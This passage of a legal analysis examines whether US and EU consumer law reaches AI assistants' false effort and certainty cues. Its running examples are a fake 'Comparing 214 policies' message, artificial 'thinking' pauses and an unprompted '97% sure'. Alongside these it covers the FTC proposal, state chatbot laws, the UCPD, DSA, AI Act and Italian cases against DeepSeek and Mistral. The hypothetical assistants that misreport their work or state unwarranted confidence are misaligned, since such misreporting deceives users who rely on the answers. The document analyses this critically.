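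A company could also avoid liability by telling users what its system prioritises. The disclosure would have to be clear and conspicuous, so a line in the terms of service would not be enough. The further the system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure would have to be. Steptoe notes that the FTC gives little guidance on what disclosure would be sufficient in practice.

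*Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) lists no events after comments closed on 31 July 2026, when the statement was still a proposal.

### Could the proposal cover false cues?

Although the FTC's examples are political, Inside Privacy reads the theory as covering "ideological or other objectives", which could include making money. In the travel-insurance example, the user expects the best policy, but the assistant recommends policy A because an insurer paid for the recommendation. The theory fits this case, but a lawyer would hardly need it, since disguised advertising was already deceptive. Even TechFreedom, which opposes the proposal, accepts that product advice based on a hidden financial interest may be deceptive (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026, *Comments of TechFreedom*).

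The theory fits faked effort less well because it concerns the steering of outputs, and neither a scripted "Comparing 214 policies" message nor an artificial pause changes which policy the assistant recommends. The message is an express false claim, so the ordinary deception test applies to it directly. A lawyer could reach the same result under the steering theory by arguing that the message is itself an output, designed to look thorough rather than to serve the user, but that takes much more argument.

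The proposal could make more difference to certainty cues. Suppose a company learns that users prefer an assistant that sounds sure, and keeps rewarding that tone in training even though it makes the stated confidence less accurate. When the model later writes "97% sure" unprompted, as in variant 3, no employee has written a false statement, but the company did decide what to reward. Under the FTC's theory, that decision could be the deceptive practice, because users expected an honest estimate and the company had trained the model to win their approval.

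The company would probably reply that overconfidence is a technical limitation, like hallucination, and so is exempt. That is a good answer for most stray percentages, but a much weaker one if the company knew how to fix the problem. Researchers have improved some models' calibration several times over by adjusting their stated confidence to match their internal signals. A company that tested such a correction and dropped it because users liked the more confident version would have made a design choice. The FTC would need internal records to prove that, and the company could still argue that the correction required too many resources, since the theory only assumes the best output that resources allow.

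The same allowance for resources would help a company that quietly reduced the amount of reasoning its subscribers received, since it could say it never promised unlimited computing power. If the screen still displayed the name of the more expensive model, the FTC would do better to challenge the label than the reduction.

Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, suggests a narrower rule that would suit effort cues. He directed the FTC's policy-planning office from 2018 to 2021, and would limit the theory to facts that someone can check, such as whether a system "consulted identified sources". This rule would clearly cover a false "Checking 200 sources", but it might not cover "Weighing your needs" unless the FTC could say what weighing involves. Confidence figures are harder to classify because a single "97% sure" is difficult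 to check, though it is not difficult to check how often a thousand such claims are right.

### The objections

Groups that often disagree both have concerns about the proposal. The Consumer Federation of America's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) calls for the FTC to withdraw the proposal entirely. The libertarian Cato Institute agrees with the FTC that some state AI laws raise free-speech problems but wants the agency to show restraint in using its own powers.

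Some critics say the FTC has little evidence. In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller calls the proposal "in search of a problem" and says it does not identify one false advertisement or deceived consumer. The FTC does cite a figure suggesting that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. Szóka and colleagues traced this to a Forbes article about an Anthropic report, which found that 8.7% of users checked important facts and claims in their conversations with Claude. They argue that the rest may have been busy or lazy. The figure also seems to leave out anyone who checked an answer somewhere else. At best it shows that people rely on AI, which is useful evidence of possible harm but not of what they think the system was designed to do.

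The advertising that the FTC quotes is also vague. Sayyed considers the slogans "Meet your thinking partner" and "truth-seeking AI companion" puffery, and would require surveys or similar evidence for each company before the FTC could claim that such slogans imply a promise about a system's objectives. This requirement is sensible for slogans and for a bare "Thinking" label, but it matters less for an express claim such as "Comparing 214 policies".

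Critics also object that "accuracy" has no clear meaning for an assistant as a whole. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026), the three advocacy groups argue that a single fact in an answer can be right or wrong, but nobody can call a search engine's ranking method or a language model's overall behaviour "accurate". They also argue that developers have to make choices about tone, personality and much else before a model is useful, so the FTC has no neutral version to compare it with. Sayyed adds that advice about a marriage has no single best answer.

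Most critics object that the FTC would be judging speech. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF ask readers to imagine the agency telling newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer about their bias. Purnell and Thierer (2026) argue in a free-market think tank's filing, *Comments of the R Street Institute*, that officials enforcing such a policy would have to compare a company's stated ideology with its code and its model's outputs. Szóka and colleagues recall that in 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced", because he could not do so without evaluating the news itself.

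Much of this criticism doesn't apply to false effort cues. To find out whether an assistant compared 214 policies, an investigator has to look at the company's logs, not decide whether policy A is good or whether the answer is politically biased. A case that Szóka and colleagues discuss actually helps to show the difference. In 2020 a federal court considered the advertising for a book on type 2 diabetes published by Agora Financial. The court would not judge whether the book's medical approach worked. But it did find two false statements in the advertising, one of which was that the approach was "scientifically proven" to reverse diabetes in 28 days, when there was no evidence of any such testing. An invented insurance comparison is a similar kind of claim, since it also reports a check that never happened. (One difference is that Agora made its claim in an advertisement, while the assistant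 makes its claim during use.)

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF also object to the FTC's proposed remedy. They say a company that makes a false claim normally has to stop making it, but the proposal would require the company to redesign its product or publish a disclaimer. The normal remedy is enough for a fake progress message, which the company can delete without changing the answer. Certainty cues are harder because changing how sure a model sounds means changing what it says.

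The proposal's politics make these problems worse. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF contrast the administration's hostility to Anthropic with its treatment of xAI. The FTC has not acted on several well-known episodes of apparent steering by xAI's assistant Grok, including unrealistic praise of Elon Musk. Sayyed argues that a safety refusal can also keep users from getting what they asked for, so if undisclosed steering is deceptive, the FTC needs evidence that users expect one kind of steering and not the other.

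The best reply to the critics is that a company should not be able to promise one thing and secretly design another. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington think tank, argues that AI's integrity has become a consumer-protection issue because people now use it for financial, legal and medical questions. Several critics accept the basic principle. Sayyed agrees that a company can deceive consumers if it hides an important gap between what it claims and how its system is designed, and Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF say that ordinary deception law may apply in such cases. The disagreement is mostly about whether the FTC may assume a company made a promise when it cannot point to one.

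Some critics would leave the problem to competition. Szóka and colleagues say that users can ask several assistants the same question and compare the answers. This might reveal a political slant, but not a false effort cue. If two assistants claim to have checked 200 sources and give the same answer, the user still can't tell whether either did.

Other opponents favour disclosure of plain facts. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF suggest that a law could require companies to publish their system prompts, the standing instructions they give their models. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency of this kind. Publishing the prompts would reveal an instruction to favour policy A or to sound certain, but not an animation that the app adds by itself.

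### State consumer law and private suits

Every state has a general law against deceptive business practices. These laws vary, but an invented comparison could violate many of them for the same reasons it could violate Section 5. Most also allow consumers to sue, which Section 5 does not, so a private lawsuit over a false cue is more likely to rely on state law.

The right to sue has limits; California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property. Someone who paid for an assistant because of a fake "Thinking" display might qualify, but the student who saw "Checking 50 sources" above a correct homework answer would not, because the answer was free.

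The best-known private suits over chatbots have involved much more serious harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide sued the company behind his companion chatbot, partly under Florida's law on deceptive practices. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed, and the parties later agreed to settle. The suit was about a chatbot that seemed like a person, so it offers little guidance on displays of work or confidence.

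### State laws on chatbots and dark patterns

The newer state laws are more specific, and their authors had other problems in mind.

| Law | What it covers | Would a faked "Thinking" display violate it? |
|---|---|---|
| California's consumer privacy statute | Consent obtained through a dark pattern does not count as consent | Only if the display affected consent to the use of personal data |
| California's bot-disclosure law (2018) | Using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote | No, because it does not hide that the assistant is software |
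| California SB 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots: notice that they are not human, suicide-prevention measures and extra protection for minors | No |
| California AB 489 (2025) | AI that implies a licensed health professional is providing its advice | No, unless it implied that a professional was doing the thinking |
| New York's AI companion law (2025) | Regular reminders that the companion is not human, and measures for users at risk of suicide | No |
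| Washington HB 2225 (2026) | Manipulative techniques that draw minors into emotional relationships with companion chatbots | Probably not, unless it encouraged emotional attachment |

California's privacy statute has the most promising wording. It defines a dark pattern as a user interface "designed or manipulated with the substantial effect ...". An invented insurance comparison could easily fit that definition. But the definition applies mainly to consent and privacy choices, so it would not help a traveller who bought the wrong policy. A legislature could cover false cues by reusing the definition in a law about purchases.

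AB 489 prohibits false suggestions that a licensed professional is involved. It covers how an AI system functions as well as how a company advertises it, so it can apply to a message inside a conversation. "A nurse is reviewing your symptoms" would be unlawful if no nurse was involved, but "Thinking about your symptoms" would probably be lawful even if no such work took place, because it doesn't mention a professional.

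A shopping assistant that faked a comparison of insurance policies and displayed "Sarah is comparing policies for you" might violate the bot-disclosure law if the company meant customers to think Sarah was human and to buy insurance as a result. If the company changed "Sarah" to "Your AI assistant", the law would no longer apply, even though the comparison would still be fake.

The companion laws in California and New York also cover a narrow range of products. They apply to systems that can sustain something like a relationship with the user, and they exclude many ordinary business uses, such as customer service. A general assistant might count as a companion for some of its users, but the notices these laws require would disclose only that they are not talking to a person. A user who knows that can still believe that the software compared 214 policies.

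Washington's law comes closest to a ban on manipulative design. It targets techniques such as making a young user feel guilty for ending a conversation. It could conceivably cover a fake pause, since users in the *Watching AI Think* study described an emotionally supportive chatbot as pausing to think about them. A lawyer would have to show that the pause was part of an effort to build or prolong an emotional relationship, so a progress bar on a homework answer would not qualify.

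### The dispute over state laws

The FTC's proposal also addresses whether federal law pre-empts, or overrides, state AI laws. The FTC says that Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act appears to force companies to alter their models' outputs to suit the state's ideology, and that federal law implicitly pre-empts such a law to the extent that the two conflict.

The choice of Colorado is odd because the state had already repealed its landmark rules, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. In May 2026 it enacted a replacement that takes effect in January 2027. According to Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF, the new law covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. It requires developers to supply documentation and businesses using the systems to notify the people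 affected. The three groups say it is inaccurate to claim that the law makes companies suppress accuracy.

The FTC's legal argument looks weak even if one accepts its view of Colorado. Sayyed points out that a company could obey both governments by adjusting its system as the state requires and then telling users that it has done so. The FTC itself says such disclosure can prevent deception. A policy statement also lacks the force of law. In 2010, an appeals court threw out a Federal Communications Commission order enforcing a 2005 policy statement on internet access against the cable company Comcast.

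A state ban on false cues would be even harder to challenge on the FTC's theory. The agency objects to state laws that, in its view, make companies deceive their users. A law against falsely claiming to have compared products would instead prohibit deception, and a company could comply without changing its recommendations.

Congress could still override such a ban. The executive order that led to the FTC's proposal also calls for federal legislation to replace conflicting state AI laws. Purnell and Thierer support a national framework. They say companies cannot build fifty versions of the same chatbot, and they count more than 1,800 pending AI bills, most of them in the states. But they would still let states enforce general laws against fraud and consumer harm. If Congress took that approach, it might override a state's specific rule on "Thinking" displays but keep the general deception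 laws that are more likely to cover a fake comparison today.

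## Could EU law now in force reach them?

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (UCPD) could reach many false cues, because it bans misleading conduct in almost any dealing between a business and a consumer. Two newer EU laws are narrower. The Digital Services Act bans some deceptive interfaces and the AI Act bans some deceptive AI systems, but their conditions exclude most false cues. The UCPD is a directive, so each member state writes the rules into national law and its own authorities enforce them.

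### What the UCPD bans

The directive applies to any statement or conduct directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. Because it covers supply as well as sales, a progress message inside an assistant can break the rules even months after the user subscribed.

Article 6 bans misleading actions. A company commits one by giving false information about certain matters, or by deceiving people about them through its overall presentation, if this is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The matters include how the company provides a product, what results to expect from it, and "tests or checks carried out on the product". "Comparing 214 policies" fits this list well because it describes both how the assistant works and a check on the policies. Even accurate information can mislead through its presentation, so a company that stretched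 a real half-second comparison over 20 seconds could still face a case.

Article 7 bans misleading omissions, which means leaving out or obscuring information the average consumer needs to make an informed decision. Silently moving an assistant's paying subscriber to a weaker model could fall under this article.

Article 8 bans aggressive practices, which rely on harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence means using a position of power to put pressure on someone. False cues usually persuade people without pressuring them, so the article fits them poorly.

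The general clause in Article 5 bans any other practice that falls short of professional diligence (the skill and care people can reasonably expect of a business) and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. It might cover an artificial pause, even though a pause contains no statement that anyone could prove false.

The directive also has a blacklist, but none of its entries covers invented effort or confidence. One bans search results that do not clearly disclose paid placement, which could cover the hidden sponsorship in the travel-insurance example if the recommendation counts as a search result. Another bans materially inaccurate information about market conditions if the trader intends it to make consumers buy on worse terms than normal. A fake comparison that led to an overpriced policy might qualify, but the authority would have to prove that intent.

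In 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidance on the UCPD that includes a section on dark patterns. The Commission considers that the directive already covers them, that an authority need not show intent, and that professional diligence requires companies to keep their interfaces from distorting consumers' decisions. The guidance does not bind courts.

Jakubek (2026), in *The Legal Uncertainty of the Regulatory Regime Governing Online Choice Architecture*, argues that EU law does not tell businesses clearly enough where lawful influence ends, which they need to know because no interface can be neutral. This is a fair criticism of the law on colours, defaults and pauses. It is much weaker for an invented comparison, because a company does not need guidance to know whether its system compared anything.

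### Proving that a cue is false

In *Dark Patterns, Enforcement, and the Emerging Digital Design Acquis*, Leiser and Santos (2024) analysed around 118 European decisions on data protection and consumer law, collected up to January 2023. They sort dark patterns by how easily an investigator can detect them. "Visible" ones are obvious on the screen, "darker" ones take some searching, and the "darkest" lie in the system's code or in a model whose outputs vary unpredictably. They conclude that the UCPD and data-protection law deal adequately with the first two groups but not the third.

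Users can see the cue, but the proof that it is false usually lies in the company's records. Article 12 of the UCPD partly addresses this by requiring member states to let courts or authorities demand evidence for a factual claim where appropriate, and treat the claim as false if the company provides none. An authority could therefore ask for the log of the comparison or the calculation behind "97% sure" without first examining the code to establish whether the claim is true. It would still need some reason to suspect the claim.

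### Which decisions count

Articles 6 and 7 apply only if a practice is likely to affect a transactional decision. The directive defines a transactional decision as one about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right. Deciding not to act also counts.

The EU's Court of Justice interprets "transactional decision" broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo*, a 2013 case about an advertised laptop that a shopper could not find in the shop, it ruled that deciding to enter a shop is a transactional decision because it is directly related to a purchase. By the same reasoning, a traveller who stops looking at other insurers because an assistant seems to have checked them has made a transactional decision, even before buying anything.

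The Commission's guidance goes further and includes decisions to keep using a service, for example by scrolling through a feed. On that reading, the UCPD could cover the student who keeps using a free assistant because of a false "Checking 50 sources" message. Unlike US unfairness law, the UCPD does not require injury. But a court might decide that asking one more homework question is too remote from any purchase. The case would be stronger if the message encouraged students to upgrade to a paid plan.

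### The average consumer's biases

EU courts judge a practice by its likely effect on an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Critics have long objected that real people are less rational than that. This matters for effort cues because Buell and Norton's labor illusion looks like a bias that the courts' average consumer would not have.

The Court addressed the criticism in November 2024 in *Compass Banca*. An Italian lender had offered people a personal loan and an unrelated insurance policy at the same time. Italy's competition authority objected that the joint offer could make customers think they had to take both. According to *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a consumer-law blog post, this was the first time the Court had elaborated on who the average consumer is, a question that behavioural research had made pressing.

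The Court accepted that cognitive biases can affect the average consumer, but held that a risk of bias does not necessarily mean that a practice materially distorts behaviour (IPPT's case summary *CJEU*, 2025). Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call this a cautious update because an authority must still have "duly established" a material distortion in the particular circumstances. The joint offer was not aggressive in itself, but such an offer could be a misleading action, depending on the circumstances (law firm Lewis Silkin's note *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test*, 2024).

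The ruling matters most for cues that make no factual claim. Suppose a company adds a silent nine-second pause because it makes answers seem more thoughtful. An authority can now argue that the average consumer shares this bias, but it still has to show an effect on decisions. The delay experiment by Tan and colleagues would not be enough, since it found no significant change in behaviour.

The authority needs *Compass Banca* much less to challenge "Comparing 214 policies", because even a careful and perfectly rational traveller would rely on a market comparison if they had no reason to doubt that it had happened.

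### The insurance recommendations under the UCPD

In variant 1, where the company faked the comparison and the policy was poor, the display is very probably a misleading action. It gives false information about whether the policies were compared, and a traveller who believed it would be less likely to look elsewhere. The traveller may also have a personal claim, because since 2022 member states have had to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies such as compensation or, where relevant, ending the contract.

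In variant 2 the policy was the best available, but the result is much the same. Article 6 requires a likely effect on a decision, not a bad outcome. Buying without comparing is a different decision from buying after a real comparison, even if both end with policy A. The good outcome would mainly reduce the compensation.

Variant 3, in which the model itself added "97% sure" after a real comparison, is a harder case, but two rulings help the authority. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), a travel agency advertised exclusive rights to certain hotels without knowing the hotels had broken the agreement. The Court ruled that false information meeting the conditions of Article 6 is unlawful even if the company took proper care. In a 2015 case against the Hungarian cable company UPC, an employee had given one customer the wrong end date for a billing period. The Court ruled that a mistake affecting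 a single customer can be a misleading practice, even if the company did not intend to mislead.

Under these rulings, the company could not defend the 97% figure by saying that it was unintended or appeared in only one conversation. It could still argue that a model's sentence differs from an employee's answer, an issue the rulings did not cover. The authority would also have to show that the number was false or ask the company to substantiate it. If the company had tested thousands of recommendations and found that those marked "97% sure" were right about 97% of the time, it would have a good defence.

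### Italy's cases on false outputs

Italy's competition authority, the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM), also enforces consumer law and has already applied these rules to AI assistants, in cases about warnings rather than displays of work. In April 2025 it opened a case against two companies behind DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant. In the opening notice, published in its *Bollettino n. 23* (2025), the AGCM alleged that DeepSeek had told users too little about the risk of hallucinations, and that this information was essential to an informed commercial decision. It relied on Italy's versions of the general clause and the bans on misleading actions and omissions.

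The case against DeepSeek went ahead even though the service was free and the company did not run advertising campaigns in Italy. The notice cites an Italian court ruling that a company can have a business interest in providing a free service. This is useful for any future case about a free assistant that displays false cues.

DeepSeek replied that no AI company has found a way to eliminate hallucinations and that it had warned its users. The warning under the chat box read "AI-generated, for reference only" or words to that effect, and answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine included a similar warning. Both warnings were in English, even when the user wrote in Italian.

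The case ended on 16 December 2025 with binding commitments and no finding that DeepSeek had broken the law. As the decision by AGCM (2025) sets out, the company agreed to:

- show a permanent notice in Italian under the chat box and on the sign-up page, telling users always to check answers because they may contain inaccuracies;
- add a further notice to answers on sensitive subjects, such as medicine, law and finance;
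- translate its terms of use into Italian; and
- reduce hallucinations by filtering its training data, training the model further, and giving it access to current information from authoritative sources.

DeepSeek had 90 days to put these measures in place, and they apply indefinitely. If it breaks the commitments, it faces a fine of €10,000 to €10 million, and repeated breaches could lead to its business being suspended for up to 30 days.

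The authority thought the new notice was clearer because it included the word "always" and explicitly mentioned inaccuracies. It also welcomed the technical work, but its decision sets no target for the error rate. In its first request for information, the authority had asked about DeepSeek's services, promotion and number of Italian users, but not specifically about how often the answers were wrong. To judge a certainty cue, an authority would need the error rate and a record of how sure the answers sounded.

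The AGCM brought a similar case against the French company Mistral, which makes the assistant Le Chat. Mistral argued that everyone knows AI systems can hallucinate, that its help centre had a page on the subject, and that Le Chat's answers generally told users to check them where necessary. The authority did not rule on the first argument, which is about what the average consumer knows. In February 2026, it accepted commitments that included a permanent notice that Le Chat can make mistakes and that users should check its answers (AGCM, 2026).

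The third case is closer to false effort cues. Scaleup's NOVA AI gives users access to several chatbots through one app. Scaleup's commitments included making clear that NOVA AI does not aggregate or process the chatbots' responses, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026). A customer who thought the app combined several models' answers would have overestimated the work behind each answer, like a traveller who believes that 214 policies were compared. This case also ended without a finding of infringement.

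A fourth case is still open. On 16 November 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Antitrust* reported that the AGCM was investigating Use AI, which sells access to models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini through a single subscription. The concerns include poor information about hallucinations, usage limits and how a trial becomes a paid subscription, as well as obstacles to cancelling within 14 days. The investigation may last up to 270 days.

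These cases show that an authority can treat an assistant's reliability as information consumers need. They are much weaker precedents for acting against false certainty, because the three closed cases ended in commitments and the remedy was mainly a general warning. An assistant can display "may contain inaccuracies" under the chat box and still write "97% sure" above it. The decisions also bind only the companies involved. But GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, a legal commentary, interprets the DeepSeek decision as a sign that the authority considers permanent notices in the user's own language effective.

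### The Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) looks more promising at first. It prohibits providers of online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. A fake comparison easily fits that description.

Two limits make Article 25 much less useful. It applies only to online platforms, which store information supplied by users and spread it to the public, as a social network or marketplace does. An assistant that writes a private answer to one person does not obviously do this. The article also excludes practices covered by the UCPD or by EU data-protection law. If "covered" means everything within the UCPD's scope, Article 25 hardly applies to dealings between businesses and consumers. If it means only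 what the UCPD prohibits, the article could fill some gaps, but it would still exclude the clearest false cues because the UCPD already bans them.

Italian regulators have disagreed about whether the DSA applies to assistants. The AGCM asked the communications regulator, AGCOM, for its opinion on DeepSeek. AGCOM declined, saying that DeepSeek works like a search engine, so the DSA applies, and that AGCOM is the authority responsible. It mentioned Article 25's ban on deceiving or manipulating users among the relevant rules, although that article does not apply to search engines as such.

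The AGCM disagreed and tested the comparison by typing "Hi, how are you?" in Italian into both services. Google returned results about a song by the singer Dalida, while DeepSeek answered that it was well and asked how the user was. The AGCM also noted that users must switch on DeepSeek's web search, and that the assistant can write poems or explain Pythagoras' theorem without searching for anything. It added that a service must legally be an intermediary, such as a host for other people's information, before it can be a search engine under the DSA, and that AGCOM had not shown that DeepSeek was an intermediary. The AGCM made much the same argument in the Mistral case.

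The Commission has since moved closer to AGCOM's view. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes this as a first for an AI assistant. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, far above the 45 million threshold. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can respond to users' queries, including by searching the web.

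The Commission designated ChatGPT as a "search engine" instead of a "platform", so the designation does not make Article 25 apply. It may not cover the whole assistant either. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* interprets it as applying to the parts of ChatGPT that retrieve information, not those that converse. A false "Searching 12 sites" message would be close to the search function, but an invented account of the model's reasoning might not be.

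The designation could still help indirectly. By January 2027 OpenAI must start assessing and reducing the serious risks its service poses to society, under independent audit. Those risks include harm to fundamental rights, which under the DSA include a high level of consumer protection. An auditor could reasonably ask whether ChatGPT's search messages match what it searched. Fines for breaking the rules can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. But the duty concerns risks across the whole service, so one false progress message would not automatically violate it.

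Vermeulen writes in *What ChatGPT's DSA designation means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI will also have to publish a repository of advertisements. If policy A appeared in ChatGPT as a paid recommendation, the repository might help an investigator discover the payment, but it would not show whether ChatGPT had compared the other 213 policies.

### The AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has a transparency rule in Article 50. Since 2 August 2026, it has required companies to design assistants so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The insurance assistant could comply by displaying "You are chatting with an AI" above its fake comparison. The article also has rules on marking AI-generated content, but none on how assistants signal effort or certainty.

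The ban in Article 5(1)(a) has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques, and breaking it can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator has to prove every element of the ban, and the Commission explained those elements in non-binding guidelines in 2025.

One condition is that a company places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. Any consumer assistant available in the EU meets this condition.

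The system must also deploy one of the prohibited techniques. Under the guidelines, deceptive techniques involve presenting false or misleading information in a way that undermines people's free choice. "Comparing 214 policies" qualifies if the comparison never happened. A company would have a weak defence if it argued that its app, not its AI model, produced the animation, because the ban applies to AI systems and customers receive the app and the model as a single product.

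Under the guidelines, a model that hallucinates, producing false statements by accident, is generally not using a deceptive technique if the company has told users about the model's limits and taken suitable precautions. But the guidelines also recognise that a system can learn manipulative behaviour from its training data or from human feedback without anyone programming it. An assistant that learned to sound certain because raters rewarded confidence might or might not count as using a deceptive technique, depending partly on what the company knew and did about it.

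The next element is material distortion of behaviour. The technique must have the aim or effect of appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause a decision they would not otherwise have made. The guidelines draw on the UCPD and require more than a minor influence. The company could argue that a reasoning display had too little effect if it raised agreement by four percentage points, as in Chen, Gao and Liang's hiring experiment.

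Significant harm is the hardest element to prove. The technique must cause such harm or be reasonably likely to, and the harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the guidelines, significance depends on how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether smaller harms accumulate. One customer wasting a few euros on a subscription would probably not be enough. A regulator might argue that the same loss across millions of subscribers is significant, but nobody has tested that argument in court.

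The table applies the disputed elements to the travel-insurance example.

| Element | Variant 1: faked comparison, poor policy | Variant 2: faked comparison, best policy | Variant 3: real comparison, unprompted "97% sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive technique | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, unless the company knew of a pattern or trained for it |
| Material distortion | Likely if the customer stopped looking elsewhere | Likely for the same reason | Possible if the customer relied on the number |
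| Significant harm | Possible, for example a large uninsured medical bill | Unlikely for this customer, possible for others | Depends on the policy and on how often the number is wrong |

A regulator has a realistic case under Article 5(1)(a) only in variant 1, and even that case may depend on what happens on the trip. If the traveller comes home healthy, the regulator would have to show that the poor cover was reasonably likely to cause serious loss. The UCPD would ban the fake comparison in variants 1 and 2 without proof of harm, so a regulator would have little reason to start with the AI Act, except perhaps for its larger fines.

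## What would the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act change?

The Digital Fairness Act (DFA) would keep the UCPD's rules against misleading consumers and add a ban on deceptive interfaces that applies to all companies, including those that run AI assistants. Fake comparisons are very probably already illegal in the EU. The DFA would therefore matter more for cues that are harder to challenge today, such as artificial pauses and false progress messages in free assistants.

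### From a directive to a regulation

The DFA would replace the UCPD with a regulation, an EU law that applies directly in every member state. The European Commission's proposal, *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), keeps the UCPD's general clause, its bans on misleading and aggressive practices, and its blacklist. The Court of Justice's rulings on the UCPD should therefore remain a good guide, including the ruling that a mistake affecting one customer can be a misleading practice.

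The Commission argues that the UCPD predates influencer marketing, personalisation and digital subscriptions. An official 2024 review of consumer law found that the existing directives were still necessary but left gaps, and that countries interpreted them differently. The Commission also wants people to have the same protection online as offline, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). This aim applies well to false effort cues, because a false progress message misleads a customer much as a salesperson would by pretending to phone other insurers.

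Another reason for the change is that the Commission wants to pursue some enforcement cases itself. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it can do so only under rules that apply directly.

### The general ban

Article 10(1) would ban any online interface that a trader designs, organises or operates "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), but without the two limits that make that article weak against false cues. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, and it has no exception for practices that the UCPD already covers. It would also replace a narrower rule on distance contracts for financial services, so it should cover the travel-insurance assistant.

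Any breach of Article 10 would automatically count as an unfair practice. This could make artificial pauses easier to challenge, because an authority might only have to show that a pause was likely to deceive or manipulate, rather than meet both conditions of the UCPD's general clause. Suppose a company delays every answer by nine seconds because users in its tests found delayed answers more thoughtful. Those tests would be good evidence of manipulation, even if nobody could show that the delay had led anyone to buy anything.

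The word "otherwise" could weaken this argument. It may imply that deception and manipulation are themselves ways of distorting economic behaviour, in which case the authority would still need to show a likely effect on decisions. Tan and colleagues' delay experiment found no significant effect of that kind, so the case could depend on how a court reads the word. The EU's legislators could avoid the problem by deleting "otherwise".

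### The blacklist

Annex I of the proposal lists practices that would be unlawful in all circumstances. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, an article in the Czech trade press, reports that the list has 62 entries, ten of them dark patterns. That article, Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, and Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) name these examples:

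- false claims that a product is nearly sold out;
- presenting a refusal as the wrong choice;
- making the highlighted option look like the only one;
- extras that the site has already ticked;
- pop-ups that nag the user;
- fake notifications; and
- free trials that quietly turn into paid subscriptions, on which the DFA also has a separate rule.

None of these is a faked display of work or an invented confidence figure. The entry on fake notifications might cover a phone alert reading "Your assistant has found three cheaper policies" if the assistant had not searched for any. It would be harder to apply to the same sentence in the middle of a conversation, because most people would not call that a notification. Unless one of the remaining entries covers faked work, an authority would have to challenge a faked "Comparing 214 policies" display under the general ban or the rules on misleading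 actions.

However, Article 10(3) would let the Commission add to or change the blacklist of dark patterns through a delegated act. The Commission adopts such an act itself, but the European Parliament or the Council (which represents national governments) can block it. Changing the UCPD's blacklist requires new legislation, which takes much longer. EU treaties do not allow delegated acts to alter the essential elements of a law, and EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects this limit to raise questions about using them to add outright bans.

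Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the Commission's power to update the digital parts of the blacklist but want it to cover the whole list. They also call the Act's title a misnomer, since the law would govern physical shops too. They are concerned with offline practices, but a wider power could also be useful for AI assistants, because a court might decide that a sentence written by a language model is not part of an online interface.

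### Is generated text part of an interface?

"Comparing 214 policies" is plainly part of the interface if a designer scripted it. The "97% sure" in variant 3 of the insurance example is harder to classify because the model wrote it unprompted.

There is a good argument that the ban should cover generated text. The DSA defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps. An assistant is software whose main purpose is to generate text, so generating text is part of operating it. The company also influences that text through training and standing instructions. If the ban excluded generated text, it would cover the buttons around a conversation but not what the assistant says.

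On the other hand, people usually distinguish an interface from the content it displays. A newspaper's website does not become a deceptive interface because one article is wrong. Recital 67 of the DSA, which explains the ban that Article 10 resembles, also refers to an interface's structure, design and functions. Those words describe a progress bar much better than a sentence in an assistant's answer.

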